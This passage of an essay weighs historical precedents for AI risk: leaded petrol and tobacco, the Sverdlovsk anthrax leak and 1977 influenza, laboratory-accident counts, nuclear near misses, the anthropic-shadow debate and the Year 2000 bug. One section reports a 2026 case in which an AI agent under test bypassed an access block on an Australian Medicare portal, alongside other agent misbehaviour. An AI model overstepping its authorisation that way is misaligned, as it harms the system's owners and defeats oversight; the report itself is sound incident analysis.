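Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco were not among the precedents for governing AI that Greminger listed, or among those in Robinson and Üzümcü's main claim. A speaker who wants to reassure an audience has little reason to mention a product that harmed people for fifty years after the first warning. These cases also lack a single event to celebrate, like the signing of the Montreal Protocol, and their victims are hard to picture. Lead, for example, took a few IQ points from each of millions of people. Pessimists do cite leaded petrol, but usually for its first fifty years rather than its later phase-out.

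Some hopeful accounts do include leaded petrol. When Algeria stopped selling it, the UN called this a "milestone for multilateralism" (UN News, *End of leaded fuel use a 'milestone for multilateralism'*). *As World Celebrates End of Leaded Petrol, Campaign Lessons Can Be Applied* (Cullinan, 2021) reported that UNEP offered the campaign as a model for phasing out fossil fuels. These accounts focus on the campaign that began in 2002, which took 19 years to end sales in more than 100 countries. Starting in 2002 makes the phase-out look like a fairly quick success, rather than the end of a century of delay that began in 1922.

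Bommasani and colleagues wrote the California report after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on regulating advanced AI. They used the cigarette companies' history to argue that AI developers should disclose what they know about risks and let outsiders check it, but said explicitly that they were not suggesting AI companies have the same motives. They also described successes in pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. Because they looked for moments when regulation could have made a difference, their cases are useful for deciding what rules to write but can't show how often regulators succeed.

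Optimists can fairly reply that institutions corrected themselves in all three cases. Patterson and Needleman overturned the lead industry's account of its product, American courts upheld limits on lead, and lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release internal documents. This is good evidence that people can recover from a slow harm even when powerful companies resist. But the correction depended on independent researchers who could still find people to study and measure the damage, and on millions of people staying alive and well enough to benefit when governments finally acted.

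## Laboratory accidents that were hidden or never counted

Patterson and Doll could show that lead and asbestos harmed people because there were many people to examine, even when companies would not help. When a dangerous microbe escapes from a laboratory, often only the staff know, and they have reasons to keep quiet. The worker responsible may be blamed, the laboratory may lose its funding, and the government that paid for the work may be embarrassed. At military laboratories, official secrecy also applies, as it does to nuclear incidents. An escape can also look like an ordinary outbreak of disease, so nobody outside thinks to ask whether a laboratory caused it.

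### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax, a bacterial disease that mostly affects livestock, killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American agencies suspected that the anthrax came from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. If they were right, the Soviet Union was probably breaking the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

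The official story was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that spring. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the story in the United States, reporting 96 human cases and 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and three of his later co-authors thought it plausible but wanted more evidence.

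Meselson could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Local medical officials told his team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The team instead compared a government list of the dead, which officials had used to compensate families, with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and interviews with relatives. This gave them details of 66 people who died and 11 who survived (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

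The investigators knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and they mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. They placed 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three others lived there. Five patients who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first patients fell ill two days later. Six villages where livestock died of anthrax lay along the same line, up to 50 km away.

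The team then found in the city airport's weather records that a northerly wind had blown along the line for most of 2 April. Winds from that direction made up fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. The team concluded that a cloud of anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day. Infected meat would have made people ill wherever they ate it, rather than only along the path of one day's wind. The same cloud killed the livestock in the official story.

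Sceptics in Russia objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the site. The team answered that a cloud widens as it drifts. In its model, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 km from the site, but the total dose across the cloud's width fell by a factor of only 4.

The evidence for where and when the release happened is very strong, but the evidence for how it happened is weaker because it comes from people who worked in the Soviet weapons programme. One of them, Kanatjan Alibekov, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. His claim that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city is a guess.

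The death toll is also uncertain. Soviet officials, who gave a false cause for the deaths, reported 64, close to the 66 that Meselson's team documented. But the team did no interviews inside Compound 19, where about 5,000 people lived, and witnesses put the toll at about 105, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

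### The influenza of 1977

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world from northeastern China and the Soviet Union. The H1N1 subtype had disappeared in 1957, so the virus mostly infected people too young to have been exposed to it before. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so 27 years of circulation would have made it very different from those strains. The most likely explanation is that it had been stored in a freezer during that time.

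Scientists disagree about how the virus got out. It may have escaped by accident from a laboratory that kept old strains, or come from a trial of a live vaccine, which contains a weakened virus that can infect people if the weakening fails. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) draws on a 2015 review of the evidence by Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall. Manheim and Lewis call it nearly certain that people introduced the virus, but consider an accident, a vaccine trial and even deliberate release to be reasonable theories.

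Some of the evidence points to vaccine work. Many samples of the virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that vaccine makers select for to weaken a virus. Other samples lacked the trait. The two explanations would overlap if such a mixture escaped while researchers were still selecting the weakened strains, which Dhawan and colleagues note is possible.

There was also a motive for such work. In 1976 an outbreak of H1N1 at an American army base led to the swine flu vaccination programme, which Hansen and Tickner counted as a false alarm. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a WHO meeting that April urged extreme caution about live vaccines made from the new strain, because they had heard that several investigators outside Western Europe were planning them. Perhaps a Chinese or Soviet vaccine facility responded to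 the American scare by thawing a virus from about 1950. If so, the response to a false alarm caused a real epidemic, but this is inferred from circumstances, and nobody has produced a record of it.

Nobody has identified the institution or even the country. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* points out that the virus may have been spreading for about a year before anyone noticed it. It may therefore have escaped somewhere other than where doctors first found it, and the laboratory itself may never have known. Another review, *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, still describes the theories of a release as unconfirmed. It seems safe to say that the virus had been in storage and very probable that human activity released it, but the evidence does not settle whether the cause was a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

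Secrecy only partly explains why this case is less famous than Sverdlovsk. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that an accident had happened, and Western scientists avoided the subject because they wanted to keep working with them during the Cold War. The idea that the virus came from a laboratory became widely accepted only around 2009.

The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens considers spread from animals to people the best-supported explanation. It has not excluded a laboratory accident, because it did not receive all the information it had asked for. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. A count of laboratory escapes should therefore list the pandemic as unknown.

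### Counts of laboratory accidents

Manheim and Lewis found 71 events between 1975 and 2016 in which people released, or came into contact with, microbes that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. The count includes deliberate uses as well as accidents, but leaves out infections that medical staff caught while treating patients. Their search, which they described as non-systematic, covered earlier reviews, official reports, books and press articles, along with the references these cited. A 2019 review of workplace infections that searched only PubMed, a database of medical research, contained three of the 71.

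The number of events known from each period depends heavily on where people looked. By my count, 28 of the 71 fall in the four years from 2003 to 2006, the period covered by accident records that a group called the Sunshine Project requested from American universities. Research on dangerous microbes also grew after someone posted anthrax to American politicians in 2001, so there may really have been more accidents in those years. But Manheim and Lewis think the small number of earlier events reflects poor records.

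Western governments have hidden accidents too. Three people died after catching infections in the American biological weapons programme, in 1951, 1959 and 1964, and the public learned of the deaths only after Congress pressed the army around the end of the Vietnam War. A later review of medical records, which are still not public, found 423 infections in the programme between 1943 and 1969.

A second count covers all kinds of microbe. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched PubMed for eight phrases such as "laboratory accident" and "pathogen escape". They also searched two databases of laboratory infections or biosafety and a disease-alert service, and accepted reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 infections of people working or studying in laboratories, eight of them fatal,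 and 16 escapes. In the worst escape, a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant in 2019 and released *Brucella* bacteria, which infected 10,528 people.

Of the 309 infections, 238 were in the United States. American laboratories do a lot of this research, but their accidents are also easier to find. According to Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023), many countries don't require anyone to report them. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. It covers only about three more years, so much of the increase probably comes from a wider search.

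Comparisons within a single country give a better idea of how much the published record leaves out. In Belgium, the public record included three laboratory infections, and an anonymous survey covering 2007 to 2012 found 74 to 95 more. If both figures cover the same years, the public record included only 3% to 4% of the infections. None of the three published infections involved the more dangerous microbes in Belgium's third risk class, but 19 to 26 of the unpublished ones did.

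Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada in nearly 22 years. In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) found nine in six years, using the incident reports that Canadian laboratories must submit to the government. That is about eleven times the yearly rate Blacksell found. The article appeared after Blacksell's search had ended, so the search could not have included it.

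Mandatory reports also help to estimate how often accidents happen, which a list of famous accidents cannot do. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 928 reported events between 2016 and 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, cite 639 reports of possible releases in the United States from 2004 to 2010. Only 11 involved infections, and nobody died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 Americans were authorized to work with the microbes covered by these reports in 2010. If the number was similar in the other years, about 1.5 in every 10,000 workers were infected each year. This is a minimum, because official reports miss some accidents that newspapers covered.

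### Capture and recapture

The overlap between two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many events are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one researcher lists 40 accidents from newspapers and another lists 30 from medical journals, with 12 accidents on both lists. The newspaper list contains 12 of the 30 accidents in the journals, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all accidents, then its 40 entries are 40% of the total, and the total is 100. In general:

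estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) / number on both

Together the lists name 58 different accidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are missing from both.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an accident's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Real lists rarely meet this condition. Fatal accidents attract both reporters and medical authors, and people who compile lists copy from each other. These tendencies make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the same two lists shared 20 accidents, the estimate would be 60. The overlap can also be too small, for example if one researcher reads mainly American sources and the other mainly Asian ones. With 6 accidents in common, the estimate would be 200.

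Statisticians with three or more lists can correct for some of this, but not for accidents that had no chance of appearing on any list. If another 50 accidents had happened in secret military programmes, both lists would look the same and the estimate would still be 100, although the true total would be 150. Sverdlovsk was an accident of this kind until reports of it reached the Western press in 1980.

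The two published counts allow a rough trial of the method. Blacksell and colleagues list 13 escapes up to 2016, and I found five of them on Manheim and Lewis's list. If that list contains only five-thirteenths of the events it was meant to cover, the true total is about 185, not the 71 it lists. But Manheim and Lewis left out unconfirmed exposures, which may explain why some of the other eight escapes are missing and would make 185 too high. Some of the official American reports they used also give neither the place nor the date, so it is hard to tell whether two entries describe the same accident.

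Laboratory escapes already count as one of the twelve hard technological risks, so finding more accidents does not add cases, but it can change the grade. The 1977 influenza and the Lanzhou leak suggest "not controlled". An optimist could reasonably argue for "held so far", because most accidents infect nobody and no deadly pandemic has been traced with certainty to a laboratory. Blacksell and colleagues also think that laboratory infections may have become rarer since the mid-twentieth century, though they warn that under-reporting could create the same impression. I think "not controlled" is the better grade, because escapes continue and most countries cannot say how many they have. If COVID-19 turned out to have come from a laboratory, "held so far" would be untenable.

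### An AI agent in a government portal

Some AI accidents also come to light late. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, entered an Australian government website without authorisation. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find information online about public spending on medicines. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused the agent access to some information, the agent bypassed the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

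OpenAI found the breach in August, during a review of its models' behaviour that began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Australian government's own systems had not detected it. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security problems. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had spent the time since August checking the facts. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public two weeks after the email, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his complaint about the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages, reports delays in Canberra too.

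The public learned of the breach 98 days after it happened, far sooner than people learned the truth about Sverdlovsk. The harm was also tiny by comparison, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But outsiders heard about it only because the company searched its own records and reported what it found, and it might not have searched them without the more conspicuous attack on Hugging Face.

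This makes the number of reported AI incidents a poor measure of a company's safety. The week before the Medicare announcement, OpenAI disclosed six other cases of its agents misbehaving. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will seem to have more accidents than one that never searches, just as American laboratories seem to have more than laboratories in countries with no duty to report.

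## Nuclear near misses and the failures nobody would survive to record

Governments have also kept quiet about nuclear incidents, and the public learned of some of the most alarming ones only decades later. These incidents matter to arguments about AI because nuclear weapons are often cited as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. How much credit people deserve for avoiding nuclear war since 1945 depends on how close it came, and on what they can infer from their own survival.

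### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships tracked the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small depth charges to signal that it should surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Navy also did not know about the nuclear torpedo on another submarine that it forced to surface four days later, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002).

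The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, whose recollections appear in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). According to Orlov, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. He then controlled his anger, consulted two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

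Orlov describes Savitsky calming down before he consulted anyone, but in popular versions the officers voted and Arkhipov alone blocked the launch. According to Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59*, the three officers could launch only if all of them agreed, which would have given Arkhipov a veto. He was there by chance, as chief of staff of the submarine's brigade.

Arkhipov gave his own account at a conference in Moscow in 1997, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, later published it. He described a danger that arose after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and Savitsky could not understand what was happening. If Savitsky had dived by instinct, Arkhipov said, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or only around it. Arkhipov played down his own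 role and how close Savitsky came to firing the torpedo, but researchers at the Archive take his account as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have fired it.

The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the order "controversial", and other submarine commanders doubted that Savitsky would have given it. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* adds that the warhead needed some preparation and that the order may have been a brief loss of temper. The two witnesses spoke from memory, 35 and 40 years after the event. Even so, both described a captain who had a nuclear weapon and could easily have believed he was under attack.

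### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that tensions were high because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was organising a military exercise. Soviet satellites then indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards four more.

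Petrov had learned in training that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and no radar had confirmed the launches. He could not be sure, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov later became famous as the man who saved the world. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the article with Forden and Postol, thinks Petrov did the right thing but did not save the world. He argues on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the claim assumes the Soviet Union would launch its missiles as soon as its sensors detected an attack. Soviet planners had instead built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, though he concedes the full story is more complicated. Bruce Blair, an American expert on Cold War nuclear strategy, thought that Soviet leaders, with only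 a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated if officers had told them an attack was under way.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, so the risk depended on how his superiors would have responded to a report of an attack, which Podvig and Blair disagree about. If half the officers who might have been on duty that night would have reported an attack, and the leaders would then have retaliated half the time, the false alarm had a 25% chance of causing nuclear war. If the chance of retaliation was only 1%, the chance of war was 0.5%.

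### How much near misses add to the estimate

Lists of nuclear near misses run to dozens of entries, but the number of incidents is weaker evidence that war was likely than it seems. The yearly risk of war from such incidents is the number per year times the chance that any one leads to war. Freitas-Groff's rule for events that have never happened gives a rough value for that chance, 0.5 / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of incidents so far. With 5 serious incidents in 80 years and no war, the chance is 8.3% per incident, and the yearly risk is about 0.5%. With 20 incidents, the chance falls to 2.4% per incident, and the yearly risk is about 0.6%.

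Quadrupling the list of near misses hardly changes the estimated annual risk of nuclear war, because each new incident adds both a chance of war and a case in which war did not follow. Evidence about how close a particular incident came to war is more useful. A single false alarm with a 25% chance of war would add about 0.3 percentage points to the average annual risk over eight decades.

### Why people feel safer after a near miss

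Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University ran experiments on how people judge near misses. In the first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants including students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure, although luck had made the difference between the near miss and the failure.

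In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. All saw the same data on equipment failure rates, and one group also read about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses made people feel safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability of failure.

People can also read a near miss as a warning. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested reactions to threats such as a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow reacted somewhat like the second group, setting up a direct communications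 link and agreeing to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

The studies are a limited guide to nuclear history. Most of the decisions were hypothetical, and Tinsley and colleagues counted only good outcomes that depended on chance, excluding those achieved by last-minute heroic efforts. Many people see Petrov's decision as such an effort. Participants in the riskier-choice studies were also given failure rates, so a lucky escape gave them little reason to feel safer. By contrast, nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war, so each peaceful year is some evidence that it is low. But a year with a near miss, such as 1962, should not count as the same kind of evidence as a quiet year.

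### The anthropic shadow

A war that killed everyone would leave no historians, so the historical record could never contain one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this form of observer selection leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happened during some past period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives one. Observers can exist afterwards if no catastrophe happened, which has probability 1 − *P*, or if one happened and people came through it, which has probability *PQ*. The chance that observers will find a catastrophe in their past is therefore:

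*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (*P*) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (*Q*), the probability that survivors will find one in their past is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. Observers who took their own past as a fair sample would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as *Q* falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

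Ćirković and colleagues call the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow. For example, geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the past million years, because nobody would be here to look for it. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had made a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and Moon with far more energy than any collider for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues rejected this argument because nobody could have observed any other outcome.

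"Anthropic Shadow" deals mainly with natural hazards and notes that deep history holds little information about most human-made ones. Others have since applied its reasoning to the Cold War, arguing that we would find ourselves in a world that had avoided nuclear war however likely that war had been, so the peace is no evidence that the risk was low.

### The case against discounting survival

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this reasoning leaves out part of the evidence. He accepts that among worlds where life has survived, the past frequency of catastrophes tends to understate the true rate. But life's survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel. The historical record is then about as reliable a guide to the true rate as a long series of coin tosses is to the bias of a coin.

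Suppose a mountaineer comes to two snow bridges that look identical. One collapses under nine climbers in ten, and the other under one in ten. She picks one at random and gets across. She could not have reached the far side if the bridge had collapsed, but the odds are now 9 to 1 that she chose the safer one. She should use the same bridge if she has to go back. If her survival were no evidence of its safety, she would have no reason to prefer it.

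Thomas also explains when survivors do mislead. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence, because this method would not have guaranteed survivors.

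To test which case is closer to humanity's, Thomas imagines a Martian, from a planet with no risk of extinction, who studies Earth's record of volcanic eruptions. She would be alive whatever had happened on Earth, so nobody would think she should discount life's survival there as evidence. He argues that a person on Earth with the same record should reach the same estimate.

The paper prompted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a post with the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Rose (2024) reported being more than 80% likely to end up agreeing with the paper entirely. In the comments, the economist Philip Trammell gave a small example. Suppose the chance of a supervolcano ending the world after one year is either one in two or one in ten, and both possibilities are equally likely. Someone who is alive in the second year should lower the probability of the more dangerous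 possibility from 50% to 36%. The two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence both give that answer, and so does ordinary updating on survival.

Lukas Finnveden replied that the theories differ slightly, at 36% and 38.5%, if a second planet also has inhabitants. But he doubted that any significant anthropic shadow exists, and Trammell attributed the difference to a separate puzzle about how many people will ever live. The blogger Scott Alexander thought a shadow might still exist if there are many inhabited planets and people accept some strange assumptions. They would have to regard themselves as a random draw only from observers at the same stage of their planets' histories. Trammell knew of nobody who had defended such a rule. The critics' argument seems stronger, because the shadow now depends on an assumption that its original proponents never stated.

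### Eighty years without nuclear war

Suppose one historian thinks the risk of nuclear war has been 0.1% a year and another thinks it has been 2%. The chance of 80 years without a nuclear war is 92% (0.999⁸⁰) at the first rate and 20% (0.98⁸⁰) at the second, so those 80 years are evidence for the lower estimate by about 4.6 to 1.

Correcting for survivorship bias means comparing only the histories that leave observers. If one in ten histories with a war would leave nobody, the chance of peace among the remaining histories is 93% at the lower risk and 22% at the higher one, a ratio of about 4.3. The table gives the result for shares other than one in ten.

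| Share of wars that would leave nobody | Chance of peace given observers, 0.1% risk | Chance of peace given observers, 2% risk | Discounted ratio | Ratio from survival itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 20% | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 93% | 22% | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 96% | 33% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 99% | 71% | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The last column gives the evidence that the discount leaves out, which is that observers are more likely to exist if the risk is low. Multiplying the last two columns gives about 4.6 in every row, which illustrates Thomas's point.

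Even people who reject his argument should discount the record very little unless they think most nuclear wars would kill everyone. Most researchers expect some people to survive even an all-out exchange, so the correction for survivorship bias matters only for a small part of the danger. It would matter far more for a hazard that could only end in extinction.

The undiscounted evidence is not very reassuring either. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would now be 82% confident in the lower one. That still leaves an 18% chance that the risk is 2% a year, and taking both possibilities into account, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 80 years is about 20%. The calculation assumes a constant risk, though the danger was surely greater in October 1962 than in most other months.

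### Caplan's inference and Russell's forecast

The economist Bryan Caplan draws the opposite conclusion from survival. In *So Far*, an essay on his blog Bet On It, he argues that true disasters must be extremely rare, because otherwise people would already be extinct or back in the Stone Age. He considers it very unlikely that humanity has "gotten lucky a million times in a row". He advises people to start from this low base rate and give heavy weight to centuries of success. He then suggests asking how long others have been predicting doom about the same thing, since he sees a long history of such predictions as a sign of paranoia.

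If Thomas is right, Caplan can treat survival as evidence. But the strength of that evidence depends on how many times humanity was actually in danger of extinction or collapse, and few of the fears that weren't realised involved such danger. The record of avoiding nuclear war covers only about 80 years. Even with a risk of 1% a year, there would have been a 45% chance of no nuclear war in that time, so the record is only weak evidence against a risk that high. Centuries of successful industrialisation don't strengthen it, because nobody had nuclear weapons for most of that time.

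Caplan's test for paranoia is also doubtful. Mazur judged more than half of the public alarms he studied to be valid, and people may keep warning about a danger for decades because it still exists.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell's forecast is a better example for optimists. Early in the Cold War, he argued that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the twentieth century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government that controlled all the major weapons. The argument sounded convincing, but none of these outcomes occurred.

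Russell's forecast was wrong even after allowing for observer selection. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to credit him. But he forecast that any survivors would end up in barbarism or under a world government, and neither happened.

Suppose someone who shared Russell's fears had put the chance of nuclear war at 90% over 50 years, or about 4.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of eighty years without nuclear war would be only 2.5%, so the record favours an annual risk of 0.1% over that estimate by about 37 to 1. It favours 0.1% over 1% by only about 2 to 1. The long peace is therefore strong evidence against the view that nuclear war was nearly certain, but weak evidence about whether the risk is small or moderate.

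Russell's forecast shows that an intelligent person can make a persuasive case for catastrophe and be mistaken. It doesn't show how often that happens, since people remember it partly because it failed. Warnings like his may also have helped prevent the catastrophe they predicted by making leaders more careful.

### The grade for nuclear war

Nuclear war fits the grade "held so far", between "not controlled" and "prevented". For eight decades, rival governments have kept their crises short of nuclear war and agreed on limits and warning systems, but nine states still have roughly 12,000 warheads between them and could use them tomorrow.

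The near misses don't change this grade, but they affect how much of it to credit to management. The surviving accounts don't settle whether B-59 surfaced peacefully mainly because the rules required several officers to agree or because of which officer happened to be aboard. The first explanation would be evidence that good procedures work, and people facing a new danger could copy those procedures. The second would be evidence of luck, which they couldn't copy.

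No list of dangers that could kill everyone can include one that did, but survival is still evidence about *s*, the share of such dangers that humanity survives. If humanity has faced *n* of them, its chance of surviving them all is *s*ⁿ. With two dangers, that chance is 16% if *s* is 40% and 81% if *s* is 90%, so survival favours the higher share by about 5 to 1. With only one danger, the ratio is little more than 2 to 1.

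## The Year 2000 bug: successful prevention or false alarm

It is hard to judge how much of the nuclear peace to credit to good management, partly because there is only one world to study. The Year 2000 bug raises the same question with better evidence, because millions of organisations faced the same deadline and prepared for it to very different degrees. Some people cite the bug as a danger averted, while others, like Pinker, cite it as a false alarm.

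### The fault and the repairs

In the 1960s, computer storage was so expensive that programmers recorded years as two digits, with 1965 as 65. Few expected their programs to still be in use in 2000. Such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 39 in 1999 (99 − 60), but as −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). Some errors appeared before 2000. In 1992, Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old American, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led a large consulting firm's international work on the bug, gives this example in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017).

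Programmers could expand every year to four digits, which was the safest and most expensive repair. A cheaper method, windowing, kept two digits but made the program interpret 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing only postpones the fault, in this example until 2020. Many companies replaced their old systems instead.

Nobody knows the total cost of preparing for the bug. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) cites a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for the United States and a journalist's estimate of $500 billion for the world. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's effort, said in an interview that he thought $200 billion was more realistic for the world (International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). Some of this money bought equipment that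 companies would have needed within a few years anyway.

### What failed

No country suffered a serious breakdown on 1 January 2000. Hundreds of smaller things went wrong, mostly in systems that handled records and payments. Some banks charged customers repeatedly for one purchase, taxi meters stopped in parts of China, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a rental that its computer treated as a century overdue. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair rather than the original bug.

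The worst failure that Martyn Thomas describes occurred in a computer system used in nine British hospitals, which began to miscalculate women's ages in January 2000 after working properly for ten years. More than 150 pregnant women therefore received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Staff discovered the error only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

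The full number of failures is unknown because organisations had no reason to publicise faults they could fix quietly. The governments of 32 countries reported no incidents to the international body collecting them, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. But the Senate committee could not confirm every failure on its own list, or that the bug had caused each one.

### What the two sides disagree about

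The economist John Quiggin made the best-known case that the bug was a scare. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepted that repairs had prevented some minor problems, but argued that organisations had wasted most of the money they spent on the bug. He would have repaired in advance only the few systems that had to run without interruption and left the rest to "fix on failure", with staff repairing faults as they appeared.

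Koskinen defended the repairs by comparing them with doing nothing. He said that if work had stopped two years before the deadline, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, and banks could not have calculated what they owed. But even if doing nothing would have been disastrous, repairing only critical systems in advance might have been nearly as safe as repairing everything, and much cheaper. Koskinen conceded that many smaller organisations had left the work until the end and come through well.

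The quiet New Year's Day doesn't show whether the Year 2000 bug was a serious danger. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that it was. A quiet day would be certain if the danger was imaginary, and still likely if it was serious and the repairs had a 90% chance of working. Seeing a quiet day should then lower their probability of a serious danger only from 50% to 47%.

We can learn more from what happened in places that did less to prepare, what testers found, which small failures remained, and what forecasters predicted.

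### Places that did less

A quiet day in a country that made no repairs would be much stronger evidence that the danger was not serious. Suppose such a country had only a 10% chance of a quiet day if the danger was serious. Observing one would then lower the probability that the danger was serious from 50% to 9%.

Quiggin's main example is Italy, where the official body responsible for dealing with the bug first met in February 1999. A British organisation, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but none of these countries had serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also reopened with few problems.

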